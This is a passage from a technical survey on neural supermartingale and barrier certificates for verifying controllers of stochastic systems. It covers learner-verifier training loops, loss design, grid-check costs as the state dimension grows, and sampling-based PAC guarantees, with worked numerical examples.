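A discrete-time proof can fail to hold for the continuous system because the discrete model is inaccurate. Replacing dX = −0.5X dt + dW with steps of length 1 gives x' = 0.5x plus noise, so the average state halves at each step. In the continuous system, the average state shrinks only to 61% of its value over the same time. Neustroev and colleagues use this example to argue that existing discrete-time certificates don't carry over to continuous time.

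An exact model of the sampled states doesn't cover the time between samples. A proof that the system reaches its target still holds, because the continuous path passes through every sampled state. But the path can enter an unsafe set and leave it between two samples. For example, a Wiener process that starts at zero leaves (−1, 1) within one unit of time with probability 0.63. A single check at the end finds it outside with probability 0.32, and 100 evenly spaced checks detect an exit with probability about 0.58.

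A safety margin can restore the guarantee. Xue's finite-horizon paper bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a short time δ, starting at least a distance r inside it, by

2n · exp(−r² / (8nS²δ)),

where n is the number of state variables and S bounds the size of σ. The bound applies if the drift can move the state by at most r/2 in that time. In the continuous version of the running example, let the safe set be |x| < 0.9 and the time step 0.1. If a discrete-time certificate keeps the sampled states within |x| ≤ 0.6, then r = 0.3 and the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step. Over 1,000 steps, this adds about 0.00002 to the failure probability.

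Digital controllers update the action at intervals and hold it constant in between, whereas the generator condition assumes that the controller reacts instantly. A continuous-time proof must therefore account for the delay, just as a discrete-time proof must account for the states between samples.

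## Retraining on counterexamples

The checks described so far all start from a finished certificate, but training rarely produces a valid one at the first attempt. When a check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed, and the learner trains on them before the next attempt. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this learner-verifier loop as a general method for certificates of stochastic systems. In the benchmarks of Badings and colleagues, the loop typically takes 3 to 10 rounds.

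### The loop step by step

To find a RASM for a required probability ρ, Žikelić and colleagues run the loop as follows:

1. Train a controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
2. Lay a grid over the state space and sort its points into three training sets: initial states, unsafe states and states outside the target.
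3. Train the certificate on these sets.
4. Compute the Lipschitz constants and check every condition.
5. If all checks pass, return the controller and the proof. Otherwise, add the failed states to the training set for the condition they violate.
6. Train both networks on the larger sets, refine the grid and go back to step 4.

The loop starts with PPO because training two networks at once can be unstable when each one's loss depends on the other. If time runs out, the algorithm returns "unknown".

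Adding the failed states to the training set matters because a few violations barely affect the average loss. Suppose V violates the decrease condition by 0.1 on a region that covers a thousandth of the state space. A thousand evenly spread training states include about one from this region, which adds only 0.0001 to the average loss. If the verifier returns 300 more states from the region, they make up almost a quarter of the enlarged training set, and the average loss rises to about 0.023.

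In the algorithm above, the training sets grow with every round, but Badings and colleagues use buffers of a fixed size and replace a fixed share of the stored states, chosen at random, with new counterexamples. They also draw fresh random states in every pass of training. Their verifier first responds to a failure by refining the grid, and returns counterexamples only once it finds a hard violation, which is a grid point where V breaks the original condition and not just the stricter one. A fixed buffer keeps each round fast, but it can drop old counterexamples, so an earlier violation may come back.

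### The training loss

Gradient descent needs a number to reduce, so the learner turns each condition into a penalty. Žikelić and colleagues add up three main penalties:

- for the initial states, the largest value of max(0, V(x) − 1);
- for the unsafe states, the largest value of max(0, 1/(1 − ρ) − V(x));
- for the expected decrease, the average over the training states of

max(0, (1/N) · Σᵢ V(f(x, π(x), ωᵢ)) − V(x) + τK),

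where ω₁, …, ω_N are random draws of the noise. The term τK is the allowance from the grid check, so the learner aims for the stricter condition that the verifier will test.

In the running example, suppose the learner has trained V(x) = ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x) only on positive states, and b is still 0. V is 0 at every negative state and can't fall there, so the verifier returns all the grid points from −1 to −0.2. At each of these states, V falls by 0.5b|x| on average. With τ = 0.02 and the true Lipschitz constant of 1, τK is 0.05. Gradient descent raises b until the average fall reaches 0.05 at every returned state. The fall is smallest at the edge of the target, x = −0.2, where it reaches 0.05 when b = 0.5.

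This certificate still fails the check. With ten noise cells, the verifier overestimates the expected next value by 0.01b, so at the edge of the target it can prove a fall of only 0.045. Training has stopped because the penalty and its gradient are zero. Badings and colleagues prevent this by adding a margin ε′ inside the penalty. With ε′ = 0.01, training continues until b = 0.6. The verifier can then prove a fall of 0.054, and the check passes.

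The learner can estimate the expected value from samples because its estimates aren't used in the proof. If a bad estimate leads to a bad candidate, the verifier will reject it. The verifier itself can't estimate the expected value this way because, as Lechner and colleagues note, sampling gives only statistical bounds.

The number of samples still influences which certificate the learner finds. The penalty ignores negative values, so errors in the two directions don't cancel. With V(x) = |x|, the true expected fall at the edge of the target exceeds τK by 0.05. Even so, with N = 1, a quarter of the noise draws produce a penalty, so training pushes V towards falling on every step instead of on average. With N = 16, fewer than one estimate in a thousand produces a penalty. Žikelić and colleagues prove that, for a certificate that passes all the checks, the loss converges to zero as N grows.

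For a logarithmic certificate, sampling also introduces an error in the opposite direction. The logarithm of a sample average is on average below the logarithm of the true average, so the learner underestimates the expected next value. For the logRASM that proved ρ = 0.9999 in the running example, the estimate from 16 samples is about 0.03 too low on average, which is small compared with the true fall of 1.33. But if V(x') is occasionally very high, a few samples can easily miss those values, and the margin has to cover the resulting underestimate.

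Badings and colleagues multiply the decrease penalty in the loss by a weight α and choose the loss's τ separately for each problem. Žikelić and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes the point where V is lowest into the target. They found that this sometimes stops the controller from drifting away from its goal during training.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A certificate can satisfy every condition and still be too steep for the grid check. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a penalty on its Lipschitz constant:

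max(0, L_V − δ / (τ · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1))).

Since K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1), the penalty is zero exactly when τK is at most δ. The designer chooses δ, the amount of the decrease that may be lost to the grid. In the running example, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02 limit L_V to 1. The certificate |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and meets this limit, but the product rule overestimates the constant as 2, so the penalty would still be 1.

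Žikelić and colleagues penalise both networks in this way, each with a fixed limit, and apply the penalty to the controller from the PPO stage onwards. Too low a limit conflicts with the safety condition. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.99, every RASM has a Lipschitz constant of at least 198, so no certificate could bring both penalties to zero under a limit of 100.

Sampled losses have another blind spot, because they depend only on the values of V, while the verifier's bounds also depend on how the network computes them. The network

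V(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

has three hidden units and equals |x| everywhere. On the box [0.4, 0.6], IBP gives [0, 1] for this network and the exact range, [0.4, 0.6], for the version with two units. The decrease penalty without its τK term is the same for both networks.

Certified training removes this blind spot by putting the verifier's own bounds into the loss. The bounds are made of matrix products and simple functions of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them. Mathiesen and colleagues train their barrier functions with the linear bounds that their verifier uses, both to satisfy the conditions and to make the certified safety probability less conservative. If such a loss is zero on boxes that cover the whole state space, the conditions are proved, apart from rounding. Certified training takes more computation, because each step has to bound V over boxes of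 states and noise instead of evaluating it at points.

### Fixed, repaired and jointly trained controllers

The loop can verify a finished controller, repair one that violates the property, or train a controller and certificate together from the start. In verification, the learner changes only the certificate, so the proof covers the controller as delivered. In repair, the learner changes the weights of both networks. In joint training, it does the same, starting from a controller trained with PPO. After repair or joint training, the proof covers only the final controller.

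Changing the controller can make a proof easier even if the original controller was good enough. Suppose the running example uses the controller u = −0.1x. At the edge of the target, |x| falls by 0.02 on average, so the system reaches the target. Ignoring the error from the noise cells, the verifier needs a mesh size below 0.0095 to prove this. If the learner can change the controller, it can keep the mesh size at τ = 0.02 and strengthen the feedback to u = −0.28x, which passes the check with 0.01 to spare. However, the loss contains no reward, so a controller that used to save energy or move smoothly may stop doing so.

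Žikelić and colleagues tested repair on a linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, all with two state variables. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. In their main experiment, covered in an earlier section, they ran PPO for 100 iterations before starting the loop. For the repair experiment, they stopped after 20 iterations, while PPO was still reducing the random exploration in the controller's actions. The table shows the highest probability proved within three hours.

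| Task | 20 iterations, controller fixed | 20 iterations, both networks trained | 100 iterations, both networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | failed (10 rounds) | 96.7% (4 rounds) | 93.3% |
| Collision avoidance | failed (9 rounds) | 80.9% (3 rounds) | 90.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | failed (7 rounds) | failed (7 rounds) | 92.1% |

Repair worked on two of the three tasks, but the pendulum needed a better starting controller. On the linear system, the controller with less pretraining ended up with the higher probability. The paper gives only one value for each setting, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. It also doesn't report a run that freezes the controller after 100 iterations, which would show whether the loop can verify a well-trained controller without changing it. The paper doesn't list running times either, so the closest substitutes are the times given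 earlier for the baseline of Badings and colleagues.

The exact percentages may be slightly too high. After a successful check, an optional step in the appendix rescales V and recomputes the probability from m, the lowest value of V on the unsafe states. The new bound requires V to fall in expectation wherever it is below m, but the verifier has checked this only where V is below 1/(1 − ρ), which can be much lower than m. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and V is at least 100 on the unsafe states, the formula gives a probability of 0.99, but the check covered only states with V below 2. If the system drifts towards the unsafe states once V exceeds 2, it could fail almost half the time.

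Using 1/(1 − ρ) in place of m gives a valid bound that is never worse than ρ. The paper doesn't state whether the reported values include this step, though non-round figures such as 93.3% suggest they do. The effect is probably small, because nothing in training pushes V far above 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe states.

The test by Badings and colleagues with controllers from other reinforcement learning algorithms, mentioned earlier, shows how much the starting controller and the loss settings matter. They trained 48 controllers, one for each combination of four algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C), three training lengths from 10,000 to a million steps, and the four tasks. The loop could adjust each controller while it ran.

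On the pendulum, the setting that worked for every controller (α = 0.1 and τ = 0.001) took 334 to 708 seconds on average. The other setting (α = 10 and τ = 0.0005) was faster where it succeeded, taking 193 to 295 seconds.

Longer pretraining often slowed the loop down and sometimes made it fail. With α = 0.1, the loop failed only on TQC and SAC controllers pretrained for a million steps. For TQC on the standard linear system, the average time rose from 171 seconds after 10,000 steps to 334 seconds after a million. Badings and colleagues suggest that these controllers may be overtrained on a reward that doesn't fully express the reach-avoid task.

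### What a failed run means

If a certificate satisfies every condition by some margin, a verifier that keeps refining its state grid and noise cells eventually proves it valid, because all the verifier's errors shrink towards zero. The loop of training and verification has no such guarantee, because the learner changes the certificate in every round. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that a new candidate need not be better than the last. Training that corrects V at the returned states can also make it violate the conditions at other states.

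A failed run therefore doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, although Žikelić and colleagues describe the controllers in their repair experiment that way. Simulation could provide the missing evidence. If a controller enters the unsafe set before the target in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs from one initial state, its true success probability there is almost certainly below 0.9, because a result this bad would otherwise have a probability below 10⁻³⁰. Simulating first would also avoid spending hours on a search that can't succeed.

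### Value functions as certificates

The value functions that Abate and colleagues turn into certificates could give the loop a better starting point. A value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ < 1. Subtracting the value function from a constant gives the certificate.

Consider a target that the system never leaves, with a reward of 1 for each step inside it and 0 elsewhere. If T is the number of steps needed to reach the target, the value function is

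U(x) = E[γ^T] / (1 − γ).

The certificate is W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(x), which is never negative. Outside the target, the current reward is zero, so U(x) = γ · E[U(x')]. The expected next value of U is therefore U(x)/γ, and W falls by (1 − γ) · U(x)/γ on average. If the expected number of steps is at most H from every state, Jensen's inequality implies that this fall is at least γ^(H−1). (The general bound in the paper is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, because it also covers goals that the system can leave.)

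In the running example, H is about 2.9, so for γ = 0.99 the certificate falls by at least 0.98 at each step. A trained value network only approximates U. If its error is at most e at every state, the guaranteed fall shrinks to 0.98 − 2e, so e must stay below 0.49. Since U goes up to 100, the network must be accurate to about half a percent of that range, even at states that training rarely visits.

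PPO already trains a value network, which with the right reward could serve as the loop's initial certificate. Abate and colleagues didn't test this. They computed exact value functions for their grid world and confirmed the satisfaction probabilities with PRISM, a tool for checking finite probabilistic models.

### Changed and uncertain dynamics

If a floor becomes slippery or a motor wears out, the system no longer matches the verified model, and the certificate may not be valid. *VeRecycle* (2025) reuses certificates after such changes. The simplest approach is to recheck the old certificate only at the states where the dynamics have changed, since the expected-decrease condition still holds everywhere else.

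If the recheck fails, part of the guarantee may survive. Let C be the set of states where the dynamics have changed, and m the lowest value of a RASM on C. Treat entering C as a failure. By the maximal inequality, the system then reaches the target safely, without entering C, with probability at least

1 − 1/min(m, 1/(1 − ρ)).

The only new quantity is m, and IBP can bound it quickly. In the running example, the RASM from an earlier section proves ρ = 0.99 and rises steeply from |x| = 0.55 to |x| = 0.9. If the dynamics change only where |x| ≥ 0.8, V is at least 71.8 there, and the guaranteed probability is still 0.986. If they change wherever |x| ≥ 0.5, V can be as low as 1.25 and the guaranteed probability drops to 0.2, although the system never gets that far from its initial states. The learner would then have to resume training from the old certificate.

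When a quantity such as friction is known in advance to be uncertain, *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats it as an extra state variable that never changes. The certificate then depends on both the state and the parameter, and the existing theorems apply without new proofs. In the running example, suppose the closed loop is x' = cx + w for an unknown constant c between 0.4 and 0.6. The certificate |x| falls by at least 0.08 outside the target for every such c, so one proof covers the whole range.

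The controllers in this framework may depend on the parameter too. That works if an operator can measure the parameter before deployment, but otherwise the controller has to be the same for every value. If the parameter can change during operation, the proof does not apply, because it assumes that this extra state variable stays constant.

Mallik and Žikelić also try to prove the opposite property where the desired one fails, since such a proof gives a definite negative answer instead of "unknown". Their example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90. Each step adds an action between 0 and 0.6, an unknown constant u₁, and noise with mean −0.25. For u₁ between 0.25 and 0.5, their certificate proves that the walk can reach 90 with probability at least 0.9.

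For u₁ between −0.25 and −0.125, a second certificate is meant to prove that no controller reaches 90 with probability above 0.9. This claim is wrong as printed. If the controller always chooses 0.6, the walk moves up by at least 0.1 per step on average, so it reaches 90 more than 99% of the time. The expected value of the certificate also rises.

Their certificates are polynomials, not neural networks, and an SMT solver checks them. A neural certificate could take the parameters as additional inputs, but each parameter would add a dimension to the verifier's grid.

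## How cost grows with state dimension and network size

Each round of the learner-verifier loop checks the certificate again over the whole state space, so the cost of one check limits which systems the loop can handle. For a grid check, the cost is roughly a product:

work = grid cells × noise cells × work to bound V once.

### Counting grid cells

Badings and colleagues cover the state space with cubes centred on the grid points. In d dimensions, the corner of a cube with side s is sd/2 from its centre in the 1-norm, so a mesh size of τ allows sides of up to 2τ/d. A unit cube then needs (d/(2τ))ᵈ cells. Increasing the dimension adds axes and also increases the number of cells along each axis, because the 1-norm sums the distances along all axes.

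The table gives the counts for τ = 0.01. The last column is a lower limit on the time for one check, using 144 noise cells and a certificate with three hidden layers of 128 units each. It assumes a graphics card that performs 80 trillion operations per second without pause, a rate that real programs never sustain.

| State variables | Cells | Cells with half the K | Time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
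| 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.002 s |
| 3 | 3.4 million | 420,000 | 0.8 s |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 100 million | 6 min |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 days |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 5.6 years |

Halving K doubles the mesh size that passes the check, which divides the count by 2ᵈ, or by 4 in two dimensions and 64 in six. Even so, halving K doesn't offset the increase from adding one state variable. To keep the count the same when going from four variables to five, K would have to be 3.6 times smaller.

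Memory also runs out early. The coordinates and mesh sizes of 1.6 billion grid points take up 32 GB, more than the 24 GB on the consumer graphics card that Badings and colleagues used. A verifier can process the grid in batches, but certified training has to store every layer's intervals until it has computed the gradient.

### What each network's size adds

The verifier evaluates the controller once per grid point, because the controller's action doesn't depend on the noise. It has to bound the certificate once per noise cell at each grid point, and each IBP pass takes as much arithmetic as two ordinary evaluations. If the two networks are equally large, the controller accounts for about 0.3% of the arithmetic. A controller with three hidden layers would have to be about 2,200 units wide to take as long as a certificate of width 128.

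Both networks also affect K, which matters more than the arithmetic. With separate constants for the state and the action,

K = L_V · (L_fx + L_fu · L_π).

If the bound on L_V doubles, K doubles, and a two-dimensional grid needs four times as many cells. The effect of L_π depends on how strongly the action moves the system. In the pendulum benchmark of Badings and colleagues, L_fx is 1.79, L_fu is 8.4, and one set of trained controllers has an average L_π bound of 0.47. Doubling that bound would almost triple the number of cells. In their collision-avoidance task, the action has little influence, and doubling the L_π bound would require only 1.6 times as many cells.

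These bounds grow quickly with depth because the product rule multiplies one constant per layer. With the usual random starting weights for ReLU networks, each extra hidden layer of 128 units multiplies the bound by about 15, although a typical small change passes through the layer at roughly its original size. Making K 15 times larger requires 225 times as many cells in two dimensions and about 50,000 times as many in four. Widening the layer to 512 units nearly doubles the factor of 15. IBP intervals widen by a smaller factor, about 6 per layer on small boxes, because units that are certainly off add no width.

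Training changes the weights, and penalties on the Lipschitz constant keep the products much smaller than this. Weighted norms and averaged activations also help. But these methods only reduce the overestimate, so an extra layer is still worthwhile only if it helps the certificate fit the conditions better.

### Three and four state variables

Badings and colleagues tested two tasks with three state variables, each with ten random seeds and a 30-minute limit. The triple integrator is a larger version of their linear system, with noise on all three variables. Their full method, with logarithmic certificates and tighter Lipschitz bounds, took 454 seconds on average to prove ρ = 0.999999, compared with 1,197 seconds without the tighter bounds. Plain RASMs with the tighter bounds passed at ρ = 0.9 but failed at 0.99.

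The planar robot has to drive around several obstacles. Only the full method succeeded on this task, taking about 300 seconds for probabilities up to 0.99 and 400 seconds for 0.9999. It failed at 0.999999.

At a mesh size of 0.01, the triple integrator needs 27 million grid points with 216 noise cells each, which is 450 times the work for the two-dimensional linear system, but the measured time at ρ = 0.999999 was only 11 times as long. The time grew less than the work partly because it includes training, which doesn't depend on the verifier's grid, and partly because the verifier started with a mesh size of 0.04, or about 420,000 cells, and refined only the cells that failed.

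The hardest task was a drone with four state variables, two positions and two velocities. Its state space is a unit cube, so the count of 1.6 billion cells at τ = 0.01 applies directly. The verifier started at τ = 0.06, with about 1.3 million cells, and each refinement could at most halve the sides of a failed cell. Halving the sides splits a cell into 16, so three such steps produce 4,096 cells. Using networks with two hidden layers instead of three, the loop proved probabilities up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only for 5 of the 10 seeds. Badings and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

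The drone result also assumes that the drone stays within the state space, which is not always true under the dynamics as printed. When its position and velocity on the first axis are both −0.5, the drone leaves the state space no matter what the controller does. The proof is sound only if the code clips the state or treats leaving as a failure.

### Five state variables

*Training with Hard Constraints* appears to contain the largest proof that covers every state, for a continuous-time system with five state variables. The system is a geometric Brownian motion with the fixed controller u = −x, and the required reach-avoid probability is 0.95. The paper uses a form of certified training, with IBP bounds on V and its generator in the loss.

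| State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h |

Each additional variable multiplied the number of boxes by 6 to 12. The certificates for four and five variables had 16 units in the second layer instead of 64, so the growth for a fixed network would be larger than the table shows.

This benchmark is easier than its dimension suggests. The unsafe region is a box in one corner that fills 10% of the state space in two dimensions but only 0.01% in five, and it lies further from the origin as the dimension grows. The hand-made certificate ‖x‖⁷⁵, which proves a probability of 0.88 in two dimensions, decreases in expectation in every dimension. If only the corner region counts as unsafe, it proves a probability above 0.9999999 in five dimensions. The experiment shows that the bounds can cover five dimensions,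 but a system without such a simple certificate could need far more boxes for verification.

Results with trained controllers support this. The largest system in the paper for which the method trained a controller with a hidden layer is a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has three state variables and must move from near-hover to forward flight. The proof took 23 hours and 167,411 boxes, equivalent to 55 along each axis. The five-dimensional proof used the equivalent of 13 per axis, and using 55 would require about 500 million boxes. A noisy Lorenz system, also with three variables, took four hours, but its controller was only a linear feedback law.

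The next table compares results across papers. The network columns list the units in each hidden layer.

| Source and task | State variables | Certificate | Controller | Noise | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues (2022), pendulum | 2 | 128, 128 | 128, 128 | 144 cells | 0.921 | up to 3 h |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, linear system | 2 | 128, 128, 128 | none | Gaussian | 0.99997 for 10 steps | a few hours |
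| Neustroev and colleagues, pendulum (rerun in *Training with Hard Constraints*) | 2 | 32, 32 | 64, 64, 64 | continuous | 0.95 | 129 s |
| Badings and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 128, 128 | 144 cells | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Badings and colleagues, triple integrator | 3 | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 128, 128 | 216 cells | 0.999999 | 454 s |
| Badings and colleagues, drone | 4 | 128, 128 | 128, 128 | 144 cells | 0.9999 (5 of 10 seeds) | up to 90 min |
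| *Training with Hard Constraints*, XV-15 | 3 | 64, 64 | 64 | continuous | 0.95 | 23 h |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, Brownian motion | 5 | 64, 16 | u = −x | continuous | 0.95 | 32 h |

The times come from different machines. Badings and colleagues used a graphics card, while *Training with Hard Constraints* ran its proofs on a desktop processor. The table omits symbolic solvers because they handle much smaller networks, which according to Mathiesen and colleagues have up to 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers.

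### Uneven grids

In the running example, the margin in the decrease condition grows with distance from the target. If we ignore the error from the noise cells, the check passes at a grid point x̃ if τ is below 0.2|x̃|. A uniform grid needs nine cells on each side of the target, but four are enough if the cells get wider further out.

The verifier of Badings and colleagues finds such a grid by refinement. When a cell fails, the verifier has already computed the expected next value at the cell's centre, so it divides the margin there by K to estimate the mesh size that would pass. It then splits the cell to about that size, up to a maximum factor per step. Branch and bound on linear relaxations likewise concentrates computation where the bounds are loose.

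Cells can also be longer along some axes than others. The weighted-norm algorithm returns a weight for each input that bounds the network's sensitivity to that input alone. If both sides of the decrease condition are a tenth as sensitive to one state variable as to the others, the cells can be ten times longer along that axis. Badings and colleagues don't use the input weights this way.

*Training with Hard Constraints* also merges neighbouring boxes that satisfy the condition by a margin. On the two-dimensional Brownian motion, it needed 607 boxes and 14 seconds, while the method of Neustroev and colleagues needed 92,911 boxes and 54 seconds. With three variables, the older method ran out of memory (128 GB) at 434,186 boxes. On the pendulum, the new method used fewer boxes (9,227 compared with 49,306) but took longer (423 seconds compared with 129), because it computes bounds throughout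 training and not only in a final check. The merging margin also needs tuning by hand. If it is too small, merging can undo earlier progress.

### Splitting the task

A long task can be hard to certify even in two dimensions. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) tried to steer an agent through a square of nine rooms without touching the walls. Their earlier RASM method failed on the whole task. They then split it into shorter trips between room centres, each with its own controller, certificate and four-hour time limit.

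The trips form a graph without cycles, and the algorithm, CLAPS, works through the rooms in order. For each trip, it searches for the highest probability it can prove, skipping trips that start in rooms it can't reach with the required probability. Each trip's target is the next trip's starting set, and each trip's guarantee holds from every state in its starting set, so the probabilities multiply. The best route had three trips, with proven probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Their product is about 33%, in line with the 33.0% the paper reports.

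If a task is split into three trips, each would need 96.6% to prove 90% overall, and with ten trips each would need 99.0%. Plain RASMs get much steeper at such values. Logarithmic certificates would suit splitting better, because ten trips at 99.9999% each lose only 0.001% in total. Splitting shortens the task but doesn't reduce the number of state variables, so each certificate must still cover all of them.

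Žikelić and colleagues also tighten the probability bound for a RASM. Suppose V shrinks by a factor γ < 1 in expectation and must rise from 1 to λ before the system can become unsafe. If the state moves at most Δ per step, this takes at least N = (λ − 1)/(L_V · Δ) steps, rounded down. The failure probability is then at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. For γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1, L_V = 5 and λ = 100, the paper gives a lower bound on the success probability of 0.99866 instead of 0.99.

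This example is too optimistic, because no certificate can have both λ = 100 and L_V = 5 in that environment. L_V must be at least 99 divided by the distance between the initial and unsafe sets, so N is at most that distance divided by Δ. A wall on the edge of the starting room would be about 0.4 away, so N is at most 4, which gives a probability of 0.9904. The theorem is correct, but it helps much less when the unsafe states are only a few steps away.

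### Using the structure of the system

For some systems, a verifier doesn't need a grid over the state space. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) treats monotone systems, in which a larger starting state always leads to a larger next state. If the unsafe set contains every state above any of its members, a few checks on the boundary can replace a search through the interior. For example, suppose states never become negative, and consider the box of states between 0 and c. If the next state from c is at most c, then the next state from anywhere in the box is at most c, so the system can't leave the box.

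The paper certifies an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The proofs establish robust safety, meaning safety under every allowed disturbance, and don't involve an expected decrease. In an expected-decrease check, monotonicity would remove the need for Lipschitz constants but not for cells. If V and the closed loop are both increasing on a cell, the highest expected next value of V occurs at the cell's top corner and the lowest current value at its bottom corner. On the positive side of the running example, three cells are enough to prove a decrease of 0.005. In higher dimensions, the verifier would still have to cover the space with such cells.

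### Checking samples instead of every state

Sampling avoids the exponential growth but gives up the guarantee at every state. *Training with Hard Constraints* includes a version of this kind, based on scenario optimisation:

1. Train the certificate on sampled states in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. V and its generator are now linear in the remaining weights.
3. Draw N random states and use linear programming to find the weights that prove the highest probability while satisfying the conditions at all N states.

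Let m be the number of free weights. If N is at least 2(log(1/δ) + m)/ϵ, then with confidence 1 − δ the conditions hold everywhere except on a set of probability at most ϵ under the sampling distribution. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The number of samples doesn't depend on the state dimension. (The reported values of ϵ are slightly lower than this formula gives, presumably because the experiments use a sharper version of the bound.)

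For the Brownian motion with ten state variables, verification with a million samples took 94 seconds and gave ϵ = 0.00013 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. If the conditions also held on the exceptional set, the certificate would prove a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994. Step 3 mattered because the certificates from ordinary training violated a condition at one or more sampled states in every case.

In ten dimensions, a region where the conditions fail can be wide even when ϵ is 0.00013. The experiment drew 70% of its samples from outside the initial, target and unsafe sets. A cube that this sampling would hit with probability 0.00013 is 42% as wide as the state space. Such a cube could cover the straight route from every initial state to the centre of the target. The PAC guarantee therefore doesn't imply any positive probability of reaching the target safely.

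Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem. If 21,000 independent runs from random initial states all succeed, the failure rate is below 0.1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, in any number of dimensions and without a certificate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* points out that such guarantees bound a rate over a distribution of trajectories and needn't cover the worst case. Sampling could miss a single bad initial state. Žikelić and colleagues add that a finite run can't always show whether the system will ever reach its target.

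Abate describes a method by Rickard and colleagues that uses samples instead of an SMT solver. The method also gives a PAC guarantee and, unlike a grid check, needs no model of the system.

Checking a dense grid without a Lipschitz allowance gives even less assurance than checking random samples. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) trains a certificate with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units for a system with one state variable, x' = 0.9x + w. It evaluates the conditions on a fine grid for time steps 0 to 10 and finds no violations. This check isn't a proof, and it provides no statistical confidence level because the grid points aren't random.
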